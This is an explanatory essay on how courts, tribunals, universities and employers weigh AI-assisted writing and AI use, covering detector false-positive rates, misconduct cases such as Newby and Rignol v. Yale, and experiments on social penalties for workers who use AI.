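A character reference is useful because its author knows the defendant. In *DPP v Khan*, a 2024 case in the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory, a reference repeatedly praised the defendant's proactive attitude to cleaning and strong aversion to disorder. The judge thought this non-specific praise strongly suggested a language model, while the defense said that someone had used computer translation. According to Law Society Journal's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom*, the judge said that people should not use language models to generate references, because it then becomes hard to know "what, if any, weight" to give the contents. He also called computer translation undesirable, because of the subtleties of language. His concern about weight is justified when a program generates the text from a short request, since generic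 praise shows only that somebody asked for it. A translation of something the referee wrote is much better evidence, because it still contains the referee's own observations.

Witness statements are a harder case because lawyers routinely draft them for clients to sign. A good lawyer first asks the client what happened and leaves out what the client cannot remember, whereas a chatbot given an incomplete account may fill the gaps with plausible detail. It can also turn "I think it was March" into "In March." A witness who rereads the result several times before a hearing may start to remember it that way. *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025), by the English law firm Lewis Silkin, therefore raises the issue of credibility as well as accuracy, since an AI-generated statement may not really be the witness's. Some bodies have responded with rules, such as the own-words rule of Australia's Fair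 Work Commission and a New South Wales Supreme Court practice note, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024), which bars people from using AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references.

An employment tribunal in London faced the problem without such a rule. In *Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni v 1. Mr M Kontis 2. Alphakon Limited* (2025), a sales manager accused the business's owner of seven acts of sexual harassment, mostly sexual remarks during her training. She had no lawyer, her first language was Greek, and she had used AI tools to produce her witness statement. Most of the alleged remarks were in Greek, and she used AI to translate some of them.

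The tribunal had her repeat the remarks in Greek at the hearing, and an interpreter translated them. One alleged remark, about what she would expect from a man who took her to a luxury hotel suite, came out essentially as she had written it. In another, she used a milder Greek word for sex at one point and a cruder one later, but the tribunal decided that the difference did not affect the substance. Her statement also said that a customer had called the owner "incompetent," which she corrected in evidence to "impotent." She explained that the owner had repeated the customer's English word to her, and the tribunal found the mistake consistent with her having misunderstood it at the time.

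The tribunal upheld six of the seven allegations and rejected the other because it preferred the owner's account of the words he had used. It also had reasons unrelated to her statement for believing her. The owner admitted telling her two of the stories, and the tribunal did not find his evidence about an erectile dysfunction product credible.

After losing, the owner and his company asked the tribunal to reconsider, partly because Miss Kaloudi Tsikni had used ChatGPT. The judge refused in September 2025. He noted in *Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni v 1. Mr M Kontis 2. Alphakon Limited* that the tribunal had known about the AI tools and taken them into account in weighing the evidence, had recalled her to testify in Greek, and had given the other side ample opportunity to test her account. Illingworth (2026) discussed the case in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, describing how her use of the tool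 to make herself understood became an argument against believing her.

The law firm didlaw's commentary *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement* (2025) infers that employment tribunals care little how a witness statement is written, as long as the facts in it are true. The tribunal's order does not go that far. The tribunal treated the drafting as relevant and dealt with the doubt by collecting better evidence. Once the witness had given her account aloud, in her own language and under questioning, the statement mattered mainly as a list of her allegations. The owner's objection was a reason to question her, which the tribunal had already done.

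Oral evidence can also show that a person doesn't understand their written submissions. In a case about moldy cheese, an employment judge found that a claimant's written submissions and statement addressed the legal issues, while her spoken arguments were vague. She had apparently used ChatGPT and added her own details. The Law Gazette reported that the judge had "a strong feeling" she was pursuing a claim she did not understand, and that he ordered her to pay a deposit and £1,000 toward the employer's costs. He accepted that she genuinely felt aggrieved. People without lawyers often can't explain the law behind their claim, whether or not they use AI. Her vagueness was good evidence that the legal argument was not hers, but only vagueness about the events would suggest that her account was untrue.

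### Complaints at work

A workplace complaint is mainly a request for an investigation, so its wording matters less. The employer needs to know what allegedly happened, when, and who saw it, and can then ask the people involved. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* reports that people now routinely use AI to draft grievances and tribunal claim forms, and that at least one party has no lawyer in a third of tribunal cases. Because AI use is so common, it does little to distinguish false complaints from true ones.

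The insurance and consulting firm Gallagher surveyed 501 UK employers. Of those reporting more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a factor, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* (2026). The article notes that AI makes it easier to raise both legitimate and spurious complaints. The survey measured only what employers blame for the increase, which could come from more false complaints or from more people with real grievances who previously did not know how to write them up.

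A long complaint full of legal terms once suggested that the writer had paid for advice or spent days on it, and so took the matter seriously. AI has made length and legal language easy to produce, so they no longer show much about the writer's seriousness, and they don't show malice either. In 2026 an employment judge told a claimant who had already won more than £53,000 for discrimination and harassment that documents apparently created by AI would have been easier to follow in her own words, the Law Society Gazette reported. The judge was criticizing her clarity, not her honesty.

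AI use can also be an innocent explanation for similar wording in two complaints. At a 2024 hearing in Ireland, a chef accused of colluding with a colleague over a sexual harassment claim said he had used ChatGPT to prepare his complaint, according to The Irish Times' *Chef says he used ChatGPT to prepare sexual harassment claim* (2024). Shared phrases would normally suggest that the complainants had worked together, but if both used a chatbot, some of the resemblance could come from the program. Investigators would do better to compare the facts alleged than the phrasing.

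### People who need help finding the words

The lawyer in Christchurch argued that some defendants cannot find the right words and should not be blamed for using AI to help. The judge partly agreed, remarking that "not all of us are as good with words as others." Judges who treat an unaided letter as a test of remorse are partly testing education. A remorseful defendant who left school early, has a language disability or is writing in a second language may produce three flat sentences, while a fluent one who feels no remorse may write a moving letter. Judges who give lawyers credit for contrition face the same problem. For some people, an AI draft may be closer to what they mean than anything they could write alone.

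The people who most need AI's help with writing are often the least able to check it. A chatbot asked for an apology will readily add feelings its user never mentioned, and someone who struggles with written English may not notice that a sentence claims too much. Needing help is a good reason not to think worse of the person, but a judge still can't tell from it which sentences the person would stand behind.

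The person's prompts can help answer that. If someone wrote a page of broken sentences about the fire and the family who owned the house, then asked the AI to tidy it up, that page is evidence of remorse, whereas a prompt containing only the judge's one-line request is not. Handing over the chat history may also reveal legal questions or other private matters. Illingworth points out that Microsoft's compliance tools let an employer's staff search prompts to its Copilot assistant, so an employee who drafts a complaint on a workplace account may already have exposed that history.

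A judge can also ask the defendant what she would like to say to the victims, with an interpreter if she needs one. Nerves and eloquence will affect her answer, as they affect any testimony, so the judge should listen for specific details, such as how the fire harmed the owners and what the defendant has done about it since.

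## How schools get from a suspicious essay to a finding of dishonesty

A school that calls a student dishonest over an essay has concluded that the text looks AI-written, that the student used AI to write it, and that this use was cheating. A student with a plain, regular style can write something that resembles a chatbot's work without using one. A student who did use a chatbot may have had permission, or good reason to think they did. Courts dealing with a false citation can skip most of these questions, because the lawyer had a duty to check it, whatever produced it. Schools usually can't, because an essay may contain no errors, leaving only an objection to how the student produced it.

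### What an AI detector measures

Suspicion often starts with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Early detectors relied on two measurements, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity is how improbable each word is, according to a language model, given the words before it. Burstiness is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Chatbots tend to choose probable words and write evenly, so these detectors treat low scores as a sign of AI. Most newer detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

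A plagiarism checker shows the source that a student copied, and anyone can compare the two passages. An AI detector returns only a label and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so nobody can check its result against anything outside the software. The score is also easy to misread. A 100% from Turnitin, whose software many universities use, means that the software classified all the text it assessed as AI-written, not that the chance of AI authorship is 100%. An essay written without AI can still get that score.

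The key figure is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly marks as AI-written. It can be very low for two leading products, GPTZero and Pangram. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and they rarely labeled these essays "AI." The false positive rates rose considerably when the label "mixed," for partly AI-written text, was also counted. With GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident results raised the rate about tenfold. A school that punishes students over a "mixed" label is therefore relying on much weaker evidence than an "AI" label would provide.

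Other detectors do far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing service, each pairing a manuscript by a non-native writer of English with its professionally edited version. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rates on human-written texts ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The same edits raised the AI scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, so a student who pays for legitimate editing may look more or less suspicious depending on which software the school bought. A school needs the false positive rate for its own product, on its own settings and on its students' kind of writing.

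Much of the concern about non-native writers goes back to a 2023 test of AI detectors, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth graders. One of the seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written. When they had it simplify the eighth graders' vocabulary, false flags increased.

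Those detectors are now old, so their error rates are poor evidence about a 2026 product. Turnitin later reported that its false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. But the company has an interest in that result, and Park and colleagues' figures show that at least some detectors still have the problem. The evidence that detectors and teachers misjudge autistic writers' style is still anecdotal.

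Detectors also miss AI text, especially when the passages are short, when human and AI sentences alternate, or when a person has edited what the AI wrote. They are best at catching students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Students who disguise it are more likely to escape detection, so the students a detector flags are not a representative sample of those who cheat, and probably don't include the most determined.

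### How often a flag is right

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector flags 80 of those 100. The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI then depends on how many of the other 900 the detector also flags.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 | 36 |
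| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 69% |
| Chance that a student with ten honest essays gets at least one false flag | about 10% | about 34% |

Both detectors could be called "at least 96% accurate on human writing," yet almost a third of the students flagged by one of them are innocent. Many schools require only that misconduct be more likely than not, and a 69% chance of guilt meets that standard. A school that convicted on a flag alone would be following its rules while wrongly punishing 36 of the 116 flagged students.

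The share of essays written by AI matters as much as the software. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 16 of them and flag about 10 honest ones, so only 62% of its flags would be right. A flag is more likely to be correct in a class where nearly everyone uses chatbots than in a seminar where students draft by hand, but schools seldom know the rate of AI use in either.

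An average rate of false flags can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest essays by students writing in a second language, and AI wrote 10 out of 100 essays from this group. It would catch 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90, so more than half of its flags on this group would be wrong.

The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for essays by one person. If a detector reacts to a student's style, it will probably do so again. Most students would then have less than a 10% chance of a false flag over ten essays, and a few would have a much higher one. A second flag would also add little evidence of cheating. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, describes such a student in a case summary in *AI and academic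 misconduct*. An autistic student accused over one essay replied that the software had already flagged another, and that the university had accepted that no AI was involved in that one. The two flags were better evidence that the software was reacting to the student's style than of a pattern of cheating, though someone who saw only the flags might have thought otherwise.

### What the court decided in *Newby*

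In January 2026, Marber (2026) overturned a university's finding of misconduct in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. The case had begun with a Turnitin score of 100%. An autistic first-year student had written an essay for a history course with help from a tutor in the university's support program. The professor gave it a zero and reported the student. According to the report, the student said that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text. The student denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, run by his parents, that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

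The university's academic integrity officer found the student responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor told the student by email that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. He advised the student to write back that he disagreed. The student appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

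The judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from the student's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied him the adviser its conduct code promised, and that the officer had not considered the contrary detector results. She added that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a meaningful appeal.

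She did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable or whether the student had used AI. When a private university in New York disciplines a student, courts ask only whether it acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. According to Newsday, the university had argued that Turnitin is "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience. Another university that relied on the same kind of score but followed its procedures carefully might win.

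The email is also weaker evidence for the student than the ruling suggests. The professor objected to a procedure that had turned his report into a verdict, but he didn't clearly say he had changed his mind about the essay. The two 0% results deserved an answer, but they are weak evidence on their own. A family can submit only the results that help, and a detector that misses a lot of AI text will often return a low score. Together, the three results show only that at least one program was badly wrong about this essay, which was a good reason for the officer to look for evidence that didn't come from a detector.

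### When using AI is cheating

Even if Turnitin had been right in *Newby*, the university would have needed to ask what the student did with Grammarly, whether the course rules permitted it, and whether he knew the rules. Those answers would show whether he broke the rules and, if so, whether he did so dishonestly or by honest mistake.

Universities sometimes treat a student's truthful account of how they wrote an essay as a confession. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student at an English university who told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because they were not a native speaker. The panel took this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. Decisions like the panel's teach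 other students to say less about how they write.

In another case, an international student said they had used Grammarly and thought the rules allowed it because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld that complaint too. Such a belief doesn't change whether the student broke a rule, but it is directly relevant to whether they meant to deceive anyone. How believable the student's claim is depends mostly on what the school told its students, which is why the OIA's *Casework note* asks universities to make clear what AI use they accept, often course by course.

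The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who told examiners that they had used AI to help write a dissertation. The university required every student to declare AI use on a form and describe it briefly, and this student had left it out. The student's admission connected the text to AI without a detector, and the form dealt with the question of permission. The omission could still have been careless, but ignorance is a much less plausible excuse when students are asked directly on a form.

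*Harris v. Adams*, a federal case from Hingham, Massachusetts, raised the same question at a high school. Two students had used AI for a history project, and the parents of one sued after the school gave him a Saturday detention and a C-plus. They asked the court to clear his record and raise the grade to a B, arguing that the school had no clear rule against what he did. According to Libertarian Guide's *Court Refuses to Set Aside Discipline of Student for Submitting AI-Generated Assignment*, the school answered that it had repeatedly taught him academic integrity, including how to use and cite AI, and that this was a plain case of dishonesty. The project cited books that do not exist. In November 2024 the judge refused to order the school to undo the discipline while the case went on.

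The school's evidence was good at every stage. The invented books were strong evidence that AI had produced the text and that nobody had checked it. The teaching on how to cite AI made it hard to believe that the student thought he could hand in the result as his own. A detector had flagged the project, but the school would have had a strong case without the detector. Judges give schools broad discretion over grades and discipline, so the ruling is weaker evidence about the student than the school's own file.

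### Comparing an essay with a chatbot's answer

Some accusations rest on a teacher's impression, or on comparing the essay with a chatbot's response to the same assignment. In *Doe v. Regents of the University of Michigan*, filed in February 2026, a University of Michigan student alleges that instructors in a Great Books course relied on "subjective judgments" and AI-generated comparisons, according to Michigan News Source's *AI on Trial* (2026). She denied using AI and submitted documents to support her account. The university put her on probation and had her write a 1,000-word reflective essay.

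The student has generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that related traits in her writing "could be misinterpreted as AI." Her claims rest partly on disability law, so a court might examine the inference itself as well as the procedure. So far the judge has ruled on her request to sue under a pseudonym, refusing it in July 2026, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

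The University of Minnesota used similar reasoning to impose a far heavier penalty, expelling a doctoral student, Yang. His examiners concluded that he had used AI on a written exam, partly because his answers resembled ChatGPT's. Expulsion can also end a foreign student's right to stay in the country. Yang's suit was one of several by accused students in early 2025. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension* covers another.

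Similarity between a student's answer and a chatbot's is hard to weigh as evidence without knowing how closely honest answers resemble the chatbot's too. People who have read the same textbook often make the same points in the same order, and the chatbot's training data probably included similar textbooks. The Christchurch judge who asked two chatbots for an apology letter had the same difficulty. Schools have exam scripts from before ChatGPT's release, so an examiner could compare a suspicious answer with those as well as with ChatGPT's output to learn whether the overlap was unusual. Sharing an odd mistake or an uncommon abbreviation with the chatbot is much stronger evidence than sharing a correct argument.

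### Drafts, version histories and oral questioning

A record of how an essay was written is better evidence than its style. Google Docs and some other word processors save earlier versions, so a teacher can often see whether the text was written over several evenings or pasted in a few large pieces. In *Harris*, the history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. A student may work quickly, or write elsewhere and paste the result in, but a gap that large needs an explanation, which the student can give.

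The OIA recommends asking explicitly for notes and drafts. It also advises universities that rely on a file's metadata, such as creation and editing times, to explain what they think it shows and let the student respond. In the autistic student's case, the university had the student's planning notes but didn't properly consider them. It had also compared the essay with the student's earlier work without sharing all the examples, so the student couldn't explain the differences. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

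Drafts help most when they address the specific suspicion. According to the OIA, a postgraduate accused over an essay with a high Turnitin score and nonexistent references said they had recorded the references wrongly because there were so many. They supplied earlier versions of the essay and the correct sources, but the university still failed them on the module. If a garbled reference in the final version appears in an early draft next to a correct title and author, the explanation is credible. Drafts that show only that the student worked on the text don't explain the references, since a person can spend weeks revising something a chatbot began.

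Version histories don't prove authorship. A student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out, and some programs type text into a document at human speed. As schools rely more on histories, more cheats will produce convincing ones. Some honest students have no history to show because they write on paper, dictate, work offline or use a program that saves nothing, and others would rather not show a teacher every abandoned sentence. A missing history is therefore weak evidence against a student whom the school hadn't told to keep one. Schools that want to use histories should tell students to keep them when setting the assignment, and should also accept photographs of handwritten notes.

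Oral questioning, which British universities call a viva, tests whether the student understands the work. Its value depends on how often honest students fail. In the 4% column of the table, 80 of the 116 flagged essays are by AI users and 36 are by honest students. If 60% of the AI users but only 10% of the honest students could not explain their essays soon after the deadline, 93% of those who failed would be AI users. About half of those who passed would also be AI users, so passing would remove most of the reason for a finding.

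After three months, perhaps 70% of the AI users and 30% of the honest students would fail the viva, and one in six of those who failed would be innocent. The international student who had used Grammarly objected that the gap between handing in the work and the viva had affected their recall. The OIA advises universities to allow for the delay. Nerves, a second language or a disability can also make an honest author perform badly. Detectors may be more likely to flag these same students, in which case the viva could wrongly fail the students whom the detector had wrongly flagged.

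Grundy, in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, argues that an initial flag can bias every later step. An examiner who has seen a score of 100% may interpret a pause as a sign of guilt. That danger is real, but a school need not discard good evidence because a poor tool prompted the search for it. A version history that contains one enormous paste is just as informative whoever asked to see it. Judgments about how a student performed are more vulnerable to bias, so the school could have someone who doesn't know the score conduct the viva. That person should ask about both the content and the process, such as which source the student read first and what they cut.

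### The Yale suspension for not being forthcoming

In *Rignol v. Yale*, the university punished a student for how he responded to the investigation before it decided whether he had cheated. He was taking a part-time executive degree at the Yale School of Management, and in spring 2024 he took a four-hour final exam that allowed books but not the internet or AI. According to the ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, a teaching assistant noticed that his exam ran to 30 pages when almost all the others were under 20. A professor then found that GPTZero rated several of his answers as likely AI-generated, that at least one overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that he had done relatively poorly on a question where AI was least useful.

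The student's exam was a PDF, and Yale wanted the file he had made it from, which could indicate when and how he had written it. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Yale says it asked five times by August 19, and that the student at one point said he was confused about what it wanted and why. Yale had asked for a Word file, and at his hearing on November 8 he explained that he had none because he had used Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file an hour after the hearing. The committee asked him to come back the same day with his laptop, and he asked to do it the following week. That evening the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming," without deciding whether he had used AI.

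He appealed, and a deputy dean asked the committee to rule on the original charge. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* reports that the committee then found he had used AI, citing strong similarities to ChatGPT's answers, and gave him an F. The suspension was not based on this finding of cheating, which came later.

Judges draw the same inference when a lawyer gives a bad account of a fake citation, and it is appealing for the same reason. The student knew which program he had used, and an honest person with a file that might clear him has good reason to send it. The committee's chair said that in his ten years on the committee, no other student had declined to produce documents. At a court hearing, a judge asked why a cooperative professional would not simply have answered that he used Pages and not Word.

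But the evidence is weaker than in the cases where lawyers were caught lying. Yale asked for something that did not exist, and the student, by taking the request literally, was unhelpful but made no false statement. He produced the file within an hour once both sides understood each other. Many innocent people would ask for a week before handing over a laptop, particularly with a year of study at stake. His months of unhelpfulness do raise the chance that he was hiding something, but the committee punished him before anyone could have examined the file closely. The people who later judged the AI charge had already decided that he was not forthcoming.

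The student argues that a year's suspension for lack of candor pushes accused students to confess falsely. He also alleges that administrators pressed him to confess and that a dean raised the possibility of deportation. His argument has force if a school can treat a denial as a lack of candor, because an innocent student then has to choose between a false confession and a second charge. It has much less force if the penalty is for withholding documents, because an innocent student can avoid that penalty by handing them over.

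No court has settled any of this. In May 2025 the judge refused to reinstate him because he had not shown that waiting would cause him irreparable harm, and she did not decide whether the process was fair or whether he had used AI. That November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts in a third amended complaint and was still far from trial. Much of the dispute over his candor is about which program he wrote the exam in, which Yale could have asked him in the first week of August 2024.

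## AI use as a mark against workers, and as a mark in their favor

Employers often know whether a worker uses AI, because many of them supply the tools and log how much each person uses them, whereas schools often struggle to establish that a student used AI. But employers disagree about what AI use shows. Some people take a colleague's AI use as a sign of laziness or weak skills, while some managers rank staff by how much AI they use and take low use as a sign of falling behind. The same employee can face both judgments, one from a coworker and the other from an executive looking at usage data.

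### How people rate colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace.

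In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a human coworker or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. The comparison with a coworker's help matters most because both groups had handed over part of the task and only the helper differed.

These employees were invented, so nobody can say whether the ratings were accurate. The participants knew almost nothing else about them. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work.

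In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 then played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had performed on the task. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick the non-user, while those who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user. All the managers were hiring for the same task, so at most one of these preferences can have been a good guess about who would do better.

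The last experiment, with 1,006 people, compared manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, with digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. Participants who did not use AI tended to see AI users as lazy and as a worse fit, especially for manual work. For the digital task, which suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and participants rated AI users as slightly better suited. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* similarly reports that people judge AI use more harshly for social tasks than for coding or scheduling.

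Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code, told some of them that another engineer had written it with AI, and asked them all to rate its author's competence. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the average competence rating, on an 11-point scale, was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. Ratings of the code itself hardly differed, at 7.02 and 6.90.

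Part of that 9% drop may be reasonable. Good code is weaker evidence of its author's skill if a program wrote some of it, so a rater who learns that AI was used should rate the engineer closer to how they would rate an unknown one. Rating the engineer lower than that would be unfair. The experiment can't show whether raters did this, because nobody rated an engineer without seeing the code. The experiments on AI-labeled apologies could separate discounting the evidence from penalizing AI use because they included unkind messages, which the label did not make look worse.

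### Workers who avoid AI when an evaluator is watching

Workers who expect a penalty may avoid AI even when it would help them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers for a real job through the online marketplace Upwork. Each sorted 50 blurry images into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or oven. After each choice, the worker saw an AI program's answer and could switch to it if it was different. Workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

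They also knew that a human resources (HR) specialist would score them, and that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. The specialist had instructions to consider only who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

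| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw AI reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Share of disagreements in which the worker switched | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible tried to look less dependent on AI, which lowered their accuracy, the quality the specialist had to judge, by almost three points. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but got no more of them right. They also became no better at choosing which suggestions to reject. When Almog simulated rejecting some of the other group's accepted suggestions at random, accuracy fell by about the same amount. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their strong track records made no difference.

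Their fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers whose AI reliance had been visible and had 93 of them score 20 profiles of other workers, each listing accuracy and AI reliance. The evaluators earned more if the worker they were paired with did well in the next session. Each extra point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three extra AI answers lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores that 70 evaluators gave, and 69 of them scored heavier reliance lower.

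Penalizing workers who relied more on AI but were just as accurate would make sense only if they were likely to do worse next time. The task gives little reason to expect that, because no worker alone was more accurate than the AI, and workers would have the AI again in the next session.

These evaluators were not managers, however, and the experiment may have influenced them. At the end of the first job, Almog let workers choose which strength the firm would emphasize in public feedback on their profiles. Workers in the visible groups read in the instructions that the feedback would also report their AI use, and that heavy reliance might concern future employers. In those groups, 26% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of the other workers. The warning came after the image task, so it can't have caused the loss of accuracy, but it may have led some of the later evaluators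 to mark AI reliance down.

### Paying to destroy an AI user's earnings

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured disapproval by how much people would spend to reduce a worker's bonus. Workers counted emoji in five picture grids and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could press a button to see a correct count from Google's Gemini. Then a representative sample of 491 people in the UK decided whether to spend part of their own 40 pence to reduce the £1 bonus of a worker with a perfect score. Each penny spent cut the bonus by five pence, and the people deciding gained nothing.

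| Tasks on which the worker used AI | Average share of bonus destroyed when deciders knew the actual use | Average share destroyed when the worker reported the use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

The median decider destroyed 20% of a full user's bonus, so a minority who destroyed much more pulled up the average. Deciders were slightly harsher, by under two points, on people who only said they had not used AI, which suggests some disbelief. Deciders who regularly used language models increased the punishment less steeply as AI use rose.

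Because the deciders gave up money to punish workers, their choices are stronger evidence of disapproval than a low rating. But they knew how many of the five tasks the worker had done with AI, so they did not have to infer laziness. They were judging whether someone who had put in less effort deserved the same reward. The experimenters had provided the button and paid for correct answers, so using it broke no rule. An employer who pays for results has less reason to object to AI use than one who pays for effort.

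### Who gets the larger penalty, and from whom

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that AI use counts against women more than men. In the code experiment, AI use lowered a female engineer's rating by 0.83 points and a male engineer's by 0.41. Going by the published averages, raters already scored the woman about 0.35 points below the man for identical code written without AI, and about 0.77 below with it. Raters also credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%, but the gap in competence ratings remained after accounting for this difference.

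However, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that if the two penalties were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. LeadDev reports a larger figure, that men who did not use AI rated women who did as 26% less competent. That figure comes from a subgroup, where chance has more influence.

Fortune (2026) describes a test in which people assessed identical AI-assisted résumés under a man's or a woman's name. Reviewers were twice as likely to question the woman's competence, and one excused the man because he "just needed a bit of help putting it together." Lean In, which campaigns for women at work, found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using AI, though some of that gap could arise because more men use it.

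Other experiments found no such difference. Reif and colleagues varied the age, gender and occupation of the employees across 384 descriptions, and the penalty was about the same. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated family doctors who advertised their AI use as less warm and less competent, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics. Acar and colleagues also found a larger penalty for older workers, but Reif and colleagues did not. Gender and age may matter more in software than elsewhere, but two or three experiments are too few to tell.

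The observer's own AI use matters more consistently. Engineers who had not adopted AI lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, compared with 0.62 for all engineers, according to Dataconomy. The hiring managers and the people who destroyed bonuses showed the same pattern. Frequent users may judge more leniently because they know better what AI users do, or because they are excusing their own habits. In either case, a low opinion of someone's AI use partly reflects how much the observer uses AI.

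*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people saw coworkers who worked with AI as dependent on it and gave them less help.

### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

Some large technology companies have instead encouraged people to see AI use as a mark in workers' favor, by counting tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and vendors charge for. At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics," which covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250 users. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days and that, according to engineers there, the people at the top produced throwaway work. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, points out that neither the chief executive nor the chief technology officer made the top 250, which,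 read literally, would mean that both were falling behind.

Gergely also interviewed staff at Microsoft and Salesforce. The table combines that reporting with Roytburg's and with accounts of Amazon from SHRM, the human resources association, and the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

| Company | What it counted | How employees raised their numbers | What the company did next |
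|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tokens | Ran AI agents that used many tokens for little result | Took the ranking down after press coverage, by May 2026 |
| Amazon | Activity on its AI platform | Gave AI trivial or unnecessary tasks | Shut the ranking down by June 2026, and told engineers in October that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value |
| Microsoft | Tokens and the share of code written by AI | Asked AI questions that the documentation answered, and had it build prototypes to throw away | Gergely reports no withdrawal |
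| Salesforce | Spending on AI coding tools, with an expected minimum of $170 a month | Had AI build things unrelated to their jobs, and aimed just above their colleagues' average | Removed the upper spending limit for some teams |
| Shopify | Tokens | No inflation reported | Renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition |

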